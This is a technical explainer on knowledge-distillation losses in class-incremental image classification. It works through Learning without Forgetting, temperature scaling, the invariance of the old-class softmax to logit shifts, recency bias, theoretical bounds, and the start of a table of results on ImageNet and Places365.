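# Distillation losses in class-incremental learning: what matching an old model's outputs protects and where it fails

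## Class-incremental learning and the distillation term

In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns new classes in steps while keeping its ability to recognise earlier ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, give the example of a face recognition system that has to add new people while still recognising existing ones. Simply training the network further on the new classes destroys most of its earlier ability. A common remedy is to add a distillation term to the training loss, which penalises changes to the network's outputs on the old classes. The term goes back to work from 2015 and 2016, and *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) and *Listen, Look, and Learn* (2026) still include versions of it.

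### A running example: 100 classes in five steps

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. Suppose a network learns the classes in five steps of 20. In step one it trains on 10,000 images and becomes a 20-way classifier. In step two it trains on 10,000 images of 20 new classes and no longer has access to the first 10,000 images. After this step it must choose among 40 classes, and after step five among all 100. The final test set has 8,000 images of old classes (the 80 from steps one to four) and 2,000 images of new ones.

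*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) introduced this kind of benchmark, in which classes are added in a fixed random order in batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. Wu and colleagues later used the five-step version to find out what goes wrong during training, as did Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*.

A network that trains on something new rapidly loses what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current images, and the values that suit the new classes are usually not the ones that suited the old classes. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), researchers in the 1980s at first hoped that the damage would be mild, because the many small weight changes might mostly cancel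 out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they do not. The same network can learn old and new material together if training mixes the two, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

Freezing every weight after step one keeps a network from forgetting the first 20 classes, but also from learning the other 80. Stability is the ability to keep old knowledge, plasticity is the ability to take in new knowledge, and most methods gain one by giving up some of the other. A single average can hide this tradeoff. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a model with 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as a model with the scores reversed.

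### Three settings

The difficulty of the problem depends on what information the model is given at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three cases.

In task-incremental learning, the model is told which group of classes to choose from. For a test photograph from step two, it would be told the step and pick one of that step's 20 classes. One could even train a separate network for each step, which would prevent forgetting entirely. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, as when a system learns to drive in one kind of weather and then in another. In class-incremental learning, the model isn't told which step a photograph comes from and has to choose among all the classes so far.

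Unlike the first setting, the last requires the model to separate classes that it never saw together. If leopards come in step one and wolves in step four, no training batch contains both, so the network is never directly trained to distinguish them. van de Ven and colleagues split the task into predicting the class within a group and inferring the group, and they report that inferring the group is often particularly difficult.

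Rebuffi and colleagues also require memory and computation to stay bounded, or grow only very slowly, as the number of classes rises. Without this requirement, one could trivially solve the problem by storing every image and retraining from scratch at each step.

Many methods keep a small set of old images, called exemplars, and replay them during later steps. For CIFAR-100 the usual total is 2,000 images, shared equally among the old classes. In the example, that gives 100 images for each of the 20 old classes in step two and 25 for each of the 80 in step five, while each new class has 500. Rebuffi and colleagues choose exemplars by herding, which picks images one at a time so that the average of their features stays as close as possible to the average for the whole class.

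### Reference points and scores

Nearly every comparison uses fine-tuning as the lower reference and joint training as the upper one. Fine-tuning trains the network on the new data with no protection for the old classes. Joint training uses the data of all steps together, which class-incremental learning does not allow. Papers differ in the details of both. For example, *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a version of fine-tuning whose loss covers the outputs of all classes so far from one whose loss covers only the current step's outputs.

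Final accuracy is the share of test images from all classes that the model classifies correctly after the last step. Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the accuracies after each step. A model that scores 80, 65, 55, 48 and 42% after five steps (invented numbers) has a final accuracy of 42% and an average incremental accuracy of 58%. The average is normally higher because it includes the early steps, when the model has fewer classes to confuse and little or nothing to forget.

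Papers that report "average accuracy" may not be reporting the same quantity. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, use the term for the mean over steps. Masana and colleagues use it for the mean over the groups of classes at one point in training. When the groups are the same size, the second quantity, measured after the last step, equals the final accuracy.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

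A classification network has two parts. The feature extractor turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. The final layer holds one list of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$ and combines it with the features into a raw score, the logit:

$$o_c(x) = w_c^{\top}\phi(x)$$

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{o_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{o_j(x)/T}}$$

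The number $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary training and testing. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose the logits for a photograph are 6 for leopard, 4 for tiger and 1 for bus. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. At $T = 2$ they are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, and at $T = 20$ they are 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. The order never changes, but at $T = 1$ the probability for bus is almost zero, while at $T = 2$ it is clear that the image looks somewhat like a tiger and much less like a bus.

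### Where distillation came from

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run large models. Averaging the predictions of many networks usually improves accuracy, but running them all for every user takes too much computing power. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that one small model can learn what a large collection of models has learned. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced a more general method and named it distillation.

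Hinton and colleagues start from the idea that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong classes contain information. In their example, a network will rarely take a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely still to take it for a carrot. An ordinary label omits this information because it marks only BMW as correct and treats all other classes alike. They therefore train the small network on the large network's probabilities, which they call soft targets. When the large network is very confident, however, the informative probabilities are tiny. For one handwritten 2, it may put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion, and for another 2 the reverse. Probabilities that small barely affect the loss. Raising the temperature makes them large enough to matter.

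The small network trains at the same high temperature and goes back to $T = 1$ afterwards. If correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add an ordinary cross-entropy term with a considerably lower weight. They also advise multiplying the soft-target term by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ and the balance between the two terms would otherwise change with the temperature. Caruana's group had avoided the problem of tiny probabilities by penalising the squared difference between the two networks' logits. Hinton and colleagues show that this method, logit matching, is a special case of distillation at high temperature.

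### Learning without Forgetting

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) uses the same loss to teach a network something extra rather than to shrink it. For example, a construction-site camera that recognises safety vests and hard hats might also have to learn to detect unsuitable footwear. The teacher, or old model, is the network as it stood before the new training began, and the student, or new model, is the network being trained.

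The procedure has four parts:

1. Run every new training image through the old model and record the probabilities it assigns to the old classes. In step two of the running example, that gives 10,000 images with 20 probabilities each.
2. Add one output unit to the final layer for each new class, with random starting weights. This adds very few parameters compared with the rest of the network.
3. Warm up the new units: freeze all the existing weights and train only the new ones until they converge. This keeps the large early errors of the random units away from the rest of the network.
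4. Unfreeze everything and train the whole network until convergence on a combined loss.

For one image $x$ with correct new class $y$, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \mathcal{R}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = -\log p_y(x)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is ordinary weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. The distillation term is

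$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{l} y'_i \log \hat{y}'_i, \qquad y'_i = \frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $l$ is the number of old classes, $y_i$ is the recorded probability for class $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the current network's probability for that class. The second formula applies to both probabilities. Raising probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them is the same as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax, so this is Hinton's loss in other notation. For fixed recorded probabilities, the term is smallest when the new model reproduces them exactly.

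Li and Hoiem set $T = 2$ after a grid search on held-out data, and $\lambda = 1$ in most experiments. A larger $\lambda$ favours the old classes over the new ones. Their formula omits the factor $T^2$, so changing the temperature also changes the effective weight of the distillation term.

In Li and Hoiem's method, the distillation term is meant to preserve the network's behaviour on old classes, such as leopards, but it is computed on images of the new classes. They do this because the old images may no longer be available, or may be proprietary or too cumbersome to reuse. Masana and colleagues cite privacy law as another reason, for example on medical data. If the network gave exactly the old outputs on every relevant image, its accuracy on the old classes could not change. The new images are a substitute for that full set. Given a photograph of a wolf, which is a new class, the old model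 must divide its probability among the classes it knows, perhaps giving 0.5 to leopard, 0.3 to tiger and the rest to others. These outputs are wrong as labels, but they record how the old model connects certain visual features to certain old classes, and training the new model to match them preserves part of that connection.

van de Ven and colleagues describe the new images as anchor points, meaning inputs at which the training holds the network's function in place. They judge that current images tend to serve well when the steps have similar structure, for instance when all of them consist of natural photographs, but that there is no general guarantee. Li and Hoiem make the same reservation about their own method, since images for the new task may sample the old domain poorly. The substitution also saves computation, because each image passes through the shared layers once and serves both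 terms of the loss.

In a longer sequence, the old model at each step is the model produced by the previous step. At step five, the targets that protect the classes from step one come from a network that has already been through three rounds of distillation, so they include any errors it picked up along the way.

### From separate tasks to one classifier

Li and Hoiem designed Learning without Forgetting (LwF) for task-incremental learning. The old and new classes had separate softmax functions, and each was tested only on images of its own classes. Rebuffi and colleagues adapted the method to a single classifier for all classes and called it LwF.MC, for multi-class. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid unit for each class, which gives a separate yes-or-no probability, and the distillation term trains each old unit to reproduce its earlier value. Papers therefore report accuracy figures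 for different losses under the name "Learning without Forgetting".

The form that became standard keeps the softmax. With $n$ old classes and $m$ new ones, Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both train on

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{n} \hat{q}_c \log q_c, \qquad q_c = \frac{e^{o_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{o_j/T}}$$

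where $\hat{q}_c$ is the same quantity computed from the old model's logits. In the running example $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 in step two to 0.67, 0.75 and finally 0.8, so that the weight on preservation grows with the number of classes there are to preserve. If there are exemplars, both terms apply to them as well as to the new images.

The softmax in the cross-entropy term covers all $n+m$ classes, old and new, while the sum in the denominator of $q_c$ covers only the $n$ old classes. This is old-class normalisation, and it is used because the old model has no outputs for the new classes. Recent methods often restrict the classes further. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* limits the cross-entropy term to the new classes and the distillation term to the old ones, so neither term compares an old class with a new one. *Listen, Look, and Learn* computes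 its distillation term separately for each step's group of classes.

### Two ways to misclassify an old image

After step five, the model may misclassify a photograph of a leopard, one of the 80 old classes. Calling it a tiger, another old class, is an old-old error, while calling it a wolf, a class added in step five, is an old-new error. Zhao and colleagues count the two types separately over the 8,000 old test images.

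Recency bias, the tendency to assign inputs to the most recently learned classes, usually shows up as old-new errors. Masana and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training data, because during a step the network sees many examples of the latest classes and few or none of the others. In a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, the bias appears as many wrong predictions in the columns for the last step's classes.

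The two errors also relate differently to the loss. When leopard and tiger are both old classes, both of their logits enter the sum in $q_c$, so a change in the gap between them raises the distillation term. The wolf logit does not enter the sum. Task-incremental tests cannot reveal this difference because the group hint removes wolf from the possible answers before the model chooses.

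## What matching old outputs constrains, worked out from the loss

The derivative of the distillation term shows how much damage the missing wolf logit allows and which changes the term prevents.

### The gradient on each old logit

Let $o_c$ be the new model's logit for old class $c$ on some image and $\hat{o}_c$ the old model's logit on the same image. The logarithm of the new model's softened probability is

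$$\log q_c = \frac{o_c}{T} - \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{o_j/T}$$

A small increase in logit $k$ adds to $\log q_k$ at the rate $1/T$, through the first part, and subtracts from every $\log q_c$ at the rate $q_k/T$, through the sum. Weighting these changes by the targets $\hat{q}_c$, which add up to one, gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}}{\partial o_k} = \frac{1}{T}\left(q_k - \hat{q}_k\right)$$

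Training moves each logit against its gradient, so an old class's logit rises if its probability is below the old model's value and falls if the probability is above it.

Suppose the old model gave a photograph the logits 4 for leopard, 1 for tiger and 0 for bus, and training has since lowered the leopard logit to 3. At $T = 1$ the old probabilities were 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the new ones are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The gradients on the logits are −0.092, 0.068 and 0.025, so the term pushes leopard up and tiger and bus down. Apart from rounding, the gradients always sum to zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The term can therefore move old logits relative to each other, but it never pushes them up or down as a group.

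When a step begins, the new model is a copy of the old one, so $q_k = \hat{q}_k$ and the distillation term's gradient is zero on every image. It stays zero during Li and Hoiem's warm-up, which trains only the new output units. The gradient can become nonzero only after the cross-entropy term has changed the outputs for the old classes.

### Why the term needs a factor of $T^2$

The temperature shrinks this gradient in two ways, which together explain the $1/T^2$ that Hinton and colleagues correct for. Dividing the logits by $T$ puts $1/T$ in front of the bracket. A higher temperature also flattens both sets of probabilities, so the difference inside the bracket shrinks by roughly another $1/T$. In the example, the gradient on the leopard logit has the following sizes:

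| Temperature | Gradient | Gradient times $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.240 |
| 20 | 0.00058 | 0.232 |

Between $T = 2$ and $T = 20$ the raw gradient falls by a factor of more than 90, while the corrected one hardly changes. The correction is rough at low temperatures, as the change from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ shows.

Distillation weights are not directly comparable between papers that use this factor and papers that omit it. Li and Hoiem omit it, so their $\lambda = 1$ at $T = 2$ equals a weight of one quarter in the convention of van de Ven and Tolias, who include it.

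### Adding a constant to every old logit

If every old logit on an image changes by the same amount $a$, the softened probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{(o_c+a)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(o_j+a)/T}} = \frac{e^{a/T}\,e^{o_c/T}}{e^{a/T}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{o_j/T}} = q_c$$

Adding a constant $a$ to every old-class logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax over the old classes by $e^{a/T}$, which cancels at any temperature. The distillation term therefore depends only on the differences between these logits. The constant can differ from image to image.

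The same leopard photograph has original logits of 4, 1 and 0, and the new class, wolf, has a logit of 2. The final classifier applies a softmax over all four classes and gives leopard 83% and wolf 11%. Lowering the three old logits by 3, to 1, −2 and −3, leaves the distillation term unchanged at any temperature. But wolf now has the highest logit and gets 72%, while leopard gets 26%. Lowering the old logits by anything more than 2 is enough to change the prediction.

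At $T = 1$ one can write the classifier's probability for an old class as a product:

$$p_c = P(\text{old}) \cdot q_c, \qquad P(\text{old}) = \frac{\sum_{j \le n} e^{o_j}}{\sum_{j \le n+m} e^{o_j}}$$

In the example, $q_c$ for leopard is 0.936 before and after the shift, while $P(\text{old})$ drops from 0.89 to 0.28. Normalising over the old classes constrains $q_c$ but not $P(\text{old})$. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same split between choosing a class within a group and inferring the group, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) cites a theoretical justification for it. The distillation term protects the choice within a group, which is what a task-incremental test measures.

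A free shift would do little harm if nothing pushed on it, but the cross-entropy term pushes on it all the time. Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *SS-IL*, trace recency bias to the gradient of that term, which for any logit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial o_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where the last symbol is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. On a photograph of a wolf, the gradient for every old class is $p_k$, which is always positive, so every old logit goes down. Exemplars push the other way, but there are far fewer of them than new images.

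The cross-entropy term lowers the old logits unevenly, with the largest drops for the classes with the highest probability, which in the example means leopard. The distillation term then restores the differences between the old logits, partly by raising leopard and partly by lowering tiger and bus. The old logits therefore fall more evenly, and the distillation term does not penalize an even fall. Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument to explain why adding the distillation term reduced their old-old errors but not their old-new errors.

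Wu and colleagues correct the level of the new-class logits after training. They freeze the network, replace each new-class logit $o$ with $\alpha o + \beta$, and fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small validation set. $\beta$ shifts the new classes relative to the old ones, an offset that old-class normalisation does not constrain. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all images and all new classes, the method can remove a general bias but not a shift that varies from image to image.

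### High temperature and logit matching

Raising the temperature does not remove the problem. Hinton and colleagues showed that distillation turns into logit matching at high temperature, and logit matching does compare levels, but their result depends on an assumption that fails here.

For large $T$, $e^{o/T}$ is approximately $1 + o/T$. Let $\bar{o}$ be the average of the $n$ old logits on the image. Then

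$$q_k \approx \frac{1 + o_k/T}{n + n\bar{o}/T} \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{o_k - \bar{o}}{T}\right)$$

Writing $d_k = o_k - \hat{o}_k$ for the change in logit $k$ and $\bar{d}$ for the average change, the gradient times $T^2$ tends to

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(d_k - \bar{d}\right)$$

and the distillation term, multiplied by $T^2$ and apart from a constant, to

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(d_k - \bar{d}\right)^2$$

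This is the squared error between the two models' logits after each model's average logit is subtracted from its own. If every logit falls by 3, then $\bar{d}$ and every $d_k$ equal −3, so the term is zero.

Hinton and colleagues assumed that both networks' logits average zero on each image. Then $\bar{d}$ vanishes and plain squared error remains. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, derived the limit without that assumption and checked whether it holds. They distilled one network into a smaller one on all of CIFAR-100 at once. The teacher's logits summed to almost zero, but the student's did not, and their sum moved further from zero as the temperature rose. So the level drifts even in ordinary distillation, where the drift is harmless because the softmax includes every class.

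Kim and colleagues also derive the limit as $T$ approaches zero, where the rescaled gradient on a logit depends only on whether that class ranks first in the new model and whether it ranks first in the old one. Adding the same constant to all of a model's logits doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't change this gradient either.

The temperature does change how much the unlikely classes count. If only the bus logit falls, from 0 to −3, the gradient on it, including the $T^2$ factor, has magnitude 0.016 at $T = 1$, 0.15 at $T = 2$ and 0.67 in the high-temperature limit. It is not clear whether such logits should be preserved. Hinton and colleagues point out that ordinary training barely constrains very negative logits, so they could be mostly noise, but that they might also carry useful information about what the large network has learned.

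Plain logit matching uses the penalty $\sum_k (o_k - \hat{o}_k)^2$, so lowering the three old logits by 3 adds 9 for each, or 27 in total, and the gradient pulls them all back up. This prevents one of the two ways the error can arise. The other is still possible because the penalty does not constrain the new logits. If the old logits stay at 4, 1 and 0 and the wolf logit rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is zero, but wolf again gets 72%. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, and these are the same as when the old logits were lowered by 3.

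### Which classes to include in the softmax

The standard form puts all old classes into one softmax. Li and Hoiem's original term instead uses a separate softmax for each old task and sums the losses, and *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) still does this, at $T = 2$. Van de Ven and Tolias add the new classes to the softmax and give them a target of zero.

With a separate softmax for each step, the shift argument applies to each group separately. In step five of the running example, there are 80 old classes in four groups of 20. A joint softmax fixes 79 differences between old logits and leaves one common offset free, while separate softmaxes fix 19 differences per group, 76 in total, and leave four offsets free. If leopards came in step one and tigers in step two, the distillation term no longer constrains the difference between the leopard and tiger logits.

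Ahn and colleagues argue that a separate softmax for each step can work better than a joint one, because the old model's logits are poorly calibrated between steps. They trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes in ten steps with 10,000 exemplars, using cross-entropy and a joint softmax over old classes. Before each step, they ran the new images through the old model. Its predictions fell overwhelmingly on classes from the most recent old step, because that step had pushed down the logits of all earlier classes. Distilling with a joint softmax trains the next model to copy this bias. Separate softmaxes avoid this because their targets don't compare classes from different steps.

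Ahn and colleagues split the cross-entropy term in the same way. New images train the new classes against each other, and exemplars train the old classes against each other, so the cross-entropy gradient on every old logit is zero for a new image. This removes the gradient that pushed the level of the old logits down, but nothing replaces it, because no part of the loss directly compares classes across the old and new groups, such as leopard and wolf.

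The next table shows how much each form of the term changes in the leopard example, using $T = 1$ for the forms that have a softmax.

| Form of the term | All old logits fall by 3 | Wolf logit rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all old classes | 0 | 0 |
| Separate softmax for each old step | 0 | 0 |
| Logit matching on old classes | +27 | 0 |
| Softmax over all classes, zero target for new ones | +1.15 | +1.15 |

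Only the last form responds to both changes, but it has a serious cost.

### A zero target for new classes

van de Ven and Tolias compute the soft targets over the old classes and then add a zero for each new class. On a leopard photograph this is the right answer. Without exemplars, however, the term applies only to new images, and there it asks for a probability of zero for the correct class.

The effect is easy to derive at $T = 1$. For a new image with correct class $y$, the combined loss is

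$$-(1-\lambda)\log p_y - \lambda\sum_{c=1}^{n}\hat{q}_c \log p_c$$

where the probabilities $p$ now come from a single softmax over all $n+m$ classes. The weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda\hat{q}_c$ are positive and add up to one, so this is a cross-entropy against one blended target. A cross-entropy with a fixed target is smallest when the prediction equals the target:

$$p_y = 1-\lambda, \qquad p_c = \lambda\,\hat{q}_c$$

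The best possible fit gives the new class a probability of $1-\lambda$. Van de Ven and Tolias set $\lambda = 1 - 1/N$ in step $N$, which equals $n/(n+m)$ when the steps are of equal size. In step five $\lambda$ is 0.8, so a perfect fit gives a wolf photograph a 20% probability of wolf. If the old model gave that photograph 0.5 for leopard and 0.3 for tiger, the optimum is 40% leopard, 24% tiger and 20% wolf, which ranks the correct class third.

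In general, the optimum gets a new image wrong if the old model gave any single class more than $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. The conflict grows with the number of steps because this threshold falls from 1 in step two, where no class can exceed it, to 0.5 in step three and 0.25 in step five.

The effect is even stronger at the temperature van de Ven and Tolias use. Their target for the new classes is exactly zero at any temperature, so the $T^2$ factor multiplies a gap that has not shrunk. With $T = 2$, $\lambda = 0.8$ and an image on which the old model is certain of one class, setting the total gradient to zero gives the new class a probability of about 2%, compared with 20% at $T = 1$.

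Old-class normalisation avoids this conflict. For the same wolf photograph, a model could give wolf 99% and divide the remaining 1% among the old classes in the old model's proportions, and both loss terms would be close to their minimum. This allows the network to learn new classes, but it also lets the probabilities of old classes fall. A loss computed only on new images cannot easily allow the first without the second, because moving probability from old classes to new ones is correct on every one of those images.

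### Outputs match only on the images in training

Everything so far concerns one image at a time. Whether matching the outputs on wolves keeps the outputs on leopards is a separate matter.

Hinton and colleagues distilled a large network for handwritten digits into a smaller one, leaving out every image of a 3. The small network made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors came from the bias for class 3, a constant that the final layer adds to that class's logit, being too low. Raising it by 3.5 left 109 errors in total and 14 on threes, so the network recognised 98.6% of the threes without having trained on any. When the training images contained only 7s and 8s, the error rate was 47.3%, and lowering the biases of those two classes by 7.6 reduced it to 13.2%. The large network's outputs on other digits carried most of the information needed to recognise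 the missing ones, but the overall level of each class's logit transferred worst. In both cases Hinton and colleagues chose the correction on the test set, so the corrected results are somewhat optimistic.

For a network whose feature extractor is frozen, one can work out the answer exactly. Suppose only the final layer trains, on new images alone and without weight decay. Each update to the weights $w_c$ is a multiple of some new image's features, so the total change $\Delta w_c$ is a combination of those features. Suppose also that training brings the distillation term, with old-class normalisation, to its minimum on every new image. Then for any two old classes $c$ and $c'$ and every new image,

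$$(\Delta w_c - \Delta w_{c'})^{\top}\phi(x) = 0$$

The difference $\Delta w_c - \Delta w_{c'}$ is a linear combination of the new images' features and is also perpendicular to all of them, so it is zero. The weights of every old class therefore change by the same vector $v$.

It follows that on any image, including a leopard photograph from step one, all old logits change by the same amount $v^{\top}\phi(x)$. The gaps between them therefore stay the same. With logit matching, $v$ is zero and the old logits don't change. In a real network the feature extractor trains too, so this argument no longer covers images outside the training set.

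### Predicting the drift

Function-space regularisation penalises changes in a network's outputs instead of its weights. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains that doing this exactly would require storing and reusing all the old data, so practical versions use a subset of inputs or a kernel-based approximation.

A kernel here is a measure of how strongly two inputs are coupled. The neural tangent kernel of two images is the dot product of the network's gradients on them, with respect to all trainable weights. If it is large, an update that changes the output on one image also changes the output on the other. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use it to predict forgetting before any new training takes place. Let $A$ stand for the old images and $B$ for the new ones. The change in the outputs on the old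 images is

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB} + \mu I)^{-1}\, r_B$$

$K_{AB}$ holds the kernel values between old and new images, and $K_{BB}$ holds those among new images. The vector $r_B$ is the old model's outputs on the new images minus their training targets, and $\mu$ is the strength of a penalty on weight changes. The formula assumes two tasks, squared error instead of cross-entropy, training to convergence, and a network whose outputs are linear in its weights near the old solution. The last condition holds exactly if the features are frozen and only approximately otherwise.

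With one old image, one new image, frozen features and $\mu = 0$, the formula gives the change in an output on the old image as the correction made on the new image times a similarity between the two. For example, suppose the old image shows a leopard, the new one shows a wolf, their similarity is 0.5, and the old model's leopard output on the wolf image is 0.6.

- With ordinary labels, the target for leopard is 0. The correction is −0.6, so the leopard output on the leopard photograph falls by 0.3.
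- If the target is the old model's own output, as in logit matching, the correction is zero and the leopard output stays where it was.
- The wolf output starts near 0 and has a target of 1. It rises by 0.5 on the leopard photograph, with or without distillation.

So in this simple setting, matching the old outputs on new images removes all drift in the old outputs on old images, but it doesn't constrain the new outputs. Without exemplars, every training image belongs to a new class, so training never pushes the new outputs down on images of an old class, such as leopards.

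Hidekel and Raviv compared the predicted change with the real one and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 in small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 (1 means that they point in the same direction). With frozen pretrained transformers, the similarity was at best within one in a million of 1. They also found that one to six directions in the space of old outputs accounted for 50 to 90% of the forgetting. When a network learned the digits in five steps of two, Learning without Forgetting reduced the drift in those vulnerable directions from 305 to 161 and the drift elsewhere from 143 to 124. A penalty aimed only at the vulnerable directions, computed on stored old inputs, reduced the drift there to 2 but left the drift elsewhere at 147. Final accuracy was similar, at 78% for the targeted penalty and 80% for Learning without Forgetting, so almost eliminating drift in the vulnerable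 directions did not improve accuracy over Learning without Forgetting.

An earlier paper, *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020), uses the same linear picture to describe learning a sequence of tasks as repeated kernel regression, assuming that the network has far more parameters than it needs and stays close to its starting point. The picture is exact for infinitely wide networks, and *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) examines whether it describes the networks people train. This matters for distillation because the result that matching on wolves protects leopards depends on the features staying fixed.

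### Bounds on old-task accuracy

Li and Hoiem listed as future work a bound on old-task performance when the preserved outputs come from a different distribution of inputs. A simple bound of this kind takes two steps. The new model can be wrong on an old image only if the old model was wrong or the two models disagree. And the rate of disagreement on old images is at most the rate on new images plus a term for how different the two sets of images are:

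$$\text{error}_{\text{old}}(\text{new model}) \le \text{error}_{\text{old}}(\text{old model}) + \text{disagreement}_{\text{new}} + D$$

Here $D$ is the largest gap, over all pairs of networks of the type considered, between how often the pair disagrees on old images and how often it disagrees on new ones. Suppose the old model is wrong on 25% of old images, the two models disagree on 5% of new images, and $D$ is 0.1. Then the new model is wrong on at most 40% of old images. If $D$ is 0.7, the bound is 100%, which holds for any model.

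*A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (2023) derives bounds of this type for domain-incremental learning, in which the classes stay the same, with Learning without Forgetting as a special case. The paper notes that the version based on current data works well only if the divergence between the old and new inputs is small.

Class-incremental learning makes the bound uninformative in two ways. First, the old model never predicts "wolf", so a new model that classifies wolves correctly disagrees with it on every wolf photograph, and the middle term is close to 100%. Comparing only each model's highest-scoring old class fixes this, but the bound then covers only confusions between old classes. Second, $D$ can be close to its maximum of 1. If some network can tell old images from new ones, then there are pairs of networks that agree on all the new images and disagree on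 all the old ones. A good class-incremental classifier has to tell old images from new ones, so the bound is weakest when old and new classes are easiest to separate.

Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, criticise distance terms like $D$ for a related reason. If the inputs of one task are the inputs of another multiplied by $s$, a standard distance between them grows with $s^2$, although the relation is trivial. Instead of using a distance, they assume that each task's inputs are some fixed transformation of earlier ones, such as a rotation, and that a single true function gives the correct output for all tasks. Their bounds then grow only with the logarithm of $s$.

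One of Peng and colleagues' theorems covers distillation as squared error between the two models' outputs on stored old inputs. After $N$ steps it bounds a weighted sum of the errors on all tasks, and the weight falls by a factor of four for each step back in time. After five steps the first task has 1/256 of the weight of the last, so the theorem guarantees very little about it. They chose these weights to keep the bound from growing exponentially, and they think a better proof might improve it. Their bound for replaying stored examples with labels is tighter, which agrees with the usual experimental result.

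The assumptions are far from practice in class-incremental learning. The theorem applies to regression, assumes that one function is correct for every task, and requires more stored examples per task than the model has parameters. In step five of the running example, each old step has 500 exemplars, while even the small network that Hidekel and Raviv trained on CIFAR-10 has about 200,000 parameters.

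*Provable Contrastive Continual Learning* (2024) studies networks that learn features by comparing images with each other. It uses the distillation loss to link the losses of two successive models on the same data, then bounds the final model's test loss by a combination of the training losses. According to *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025), most guarantees in the field are for linear models or close relatives of them, and often assume that some model of that type fits all tasks. Hidekel and Raviv list cross-entropy, changing features and long task sequences as open problems for their own theory, and class-incremental learning with distillation usually involves all three.

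## Comparisons without exemplars: which inputs carry old knowledge

Without exemplars, the distillation term can be computed only on images from the current step or on substitutes for them. In several experiments, the choice of these images matters far more than the form of the targets.

### New images in place of old ones

Li and Hoiem started with AlexNet, an early deep network for images, trained on either the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet or the 365 scene classes in Places365. They then added one smaller task, which was to recognize everyday objects and animals (PASCAL VOC), bird species (CUB) or handwritten digits (MNIST), and every test was task-incremental.

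The table gives old-task accuracy, in per cent, after the network learned the new task. Training with frozen features changes nothing that the old task uses, so the frozen-features column also gives the accuracy before the new task.

| Old task → new task | Frozen features | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → VOC | 57.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet → CUB | 57.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
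| Places365 → CUB | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

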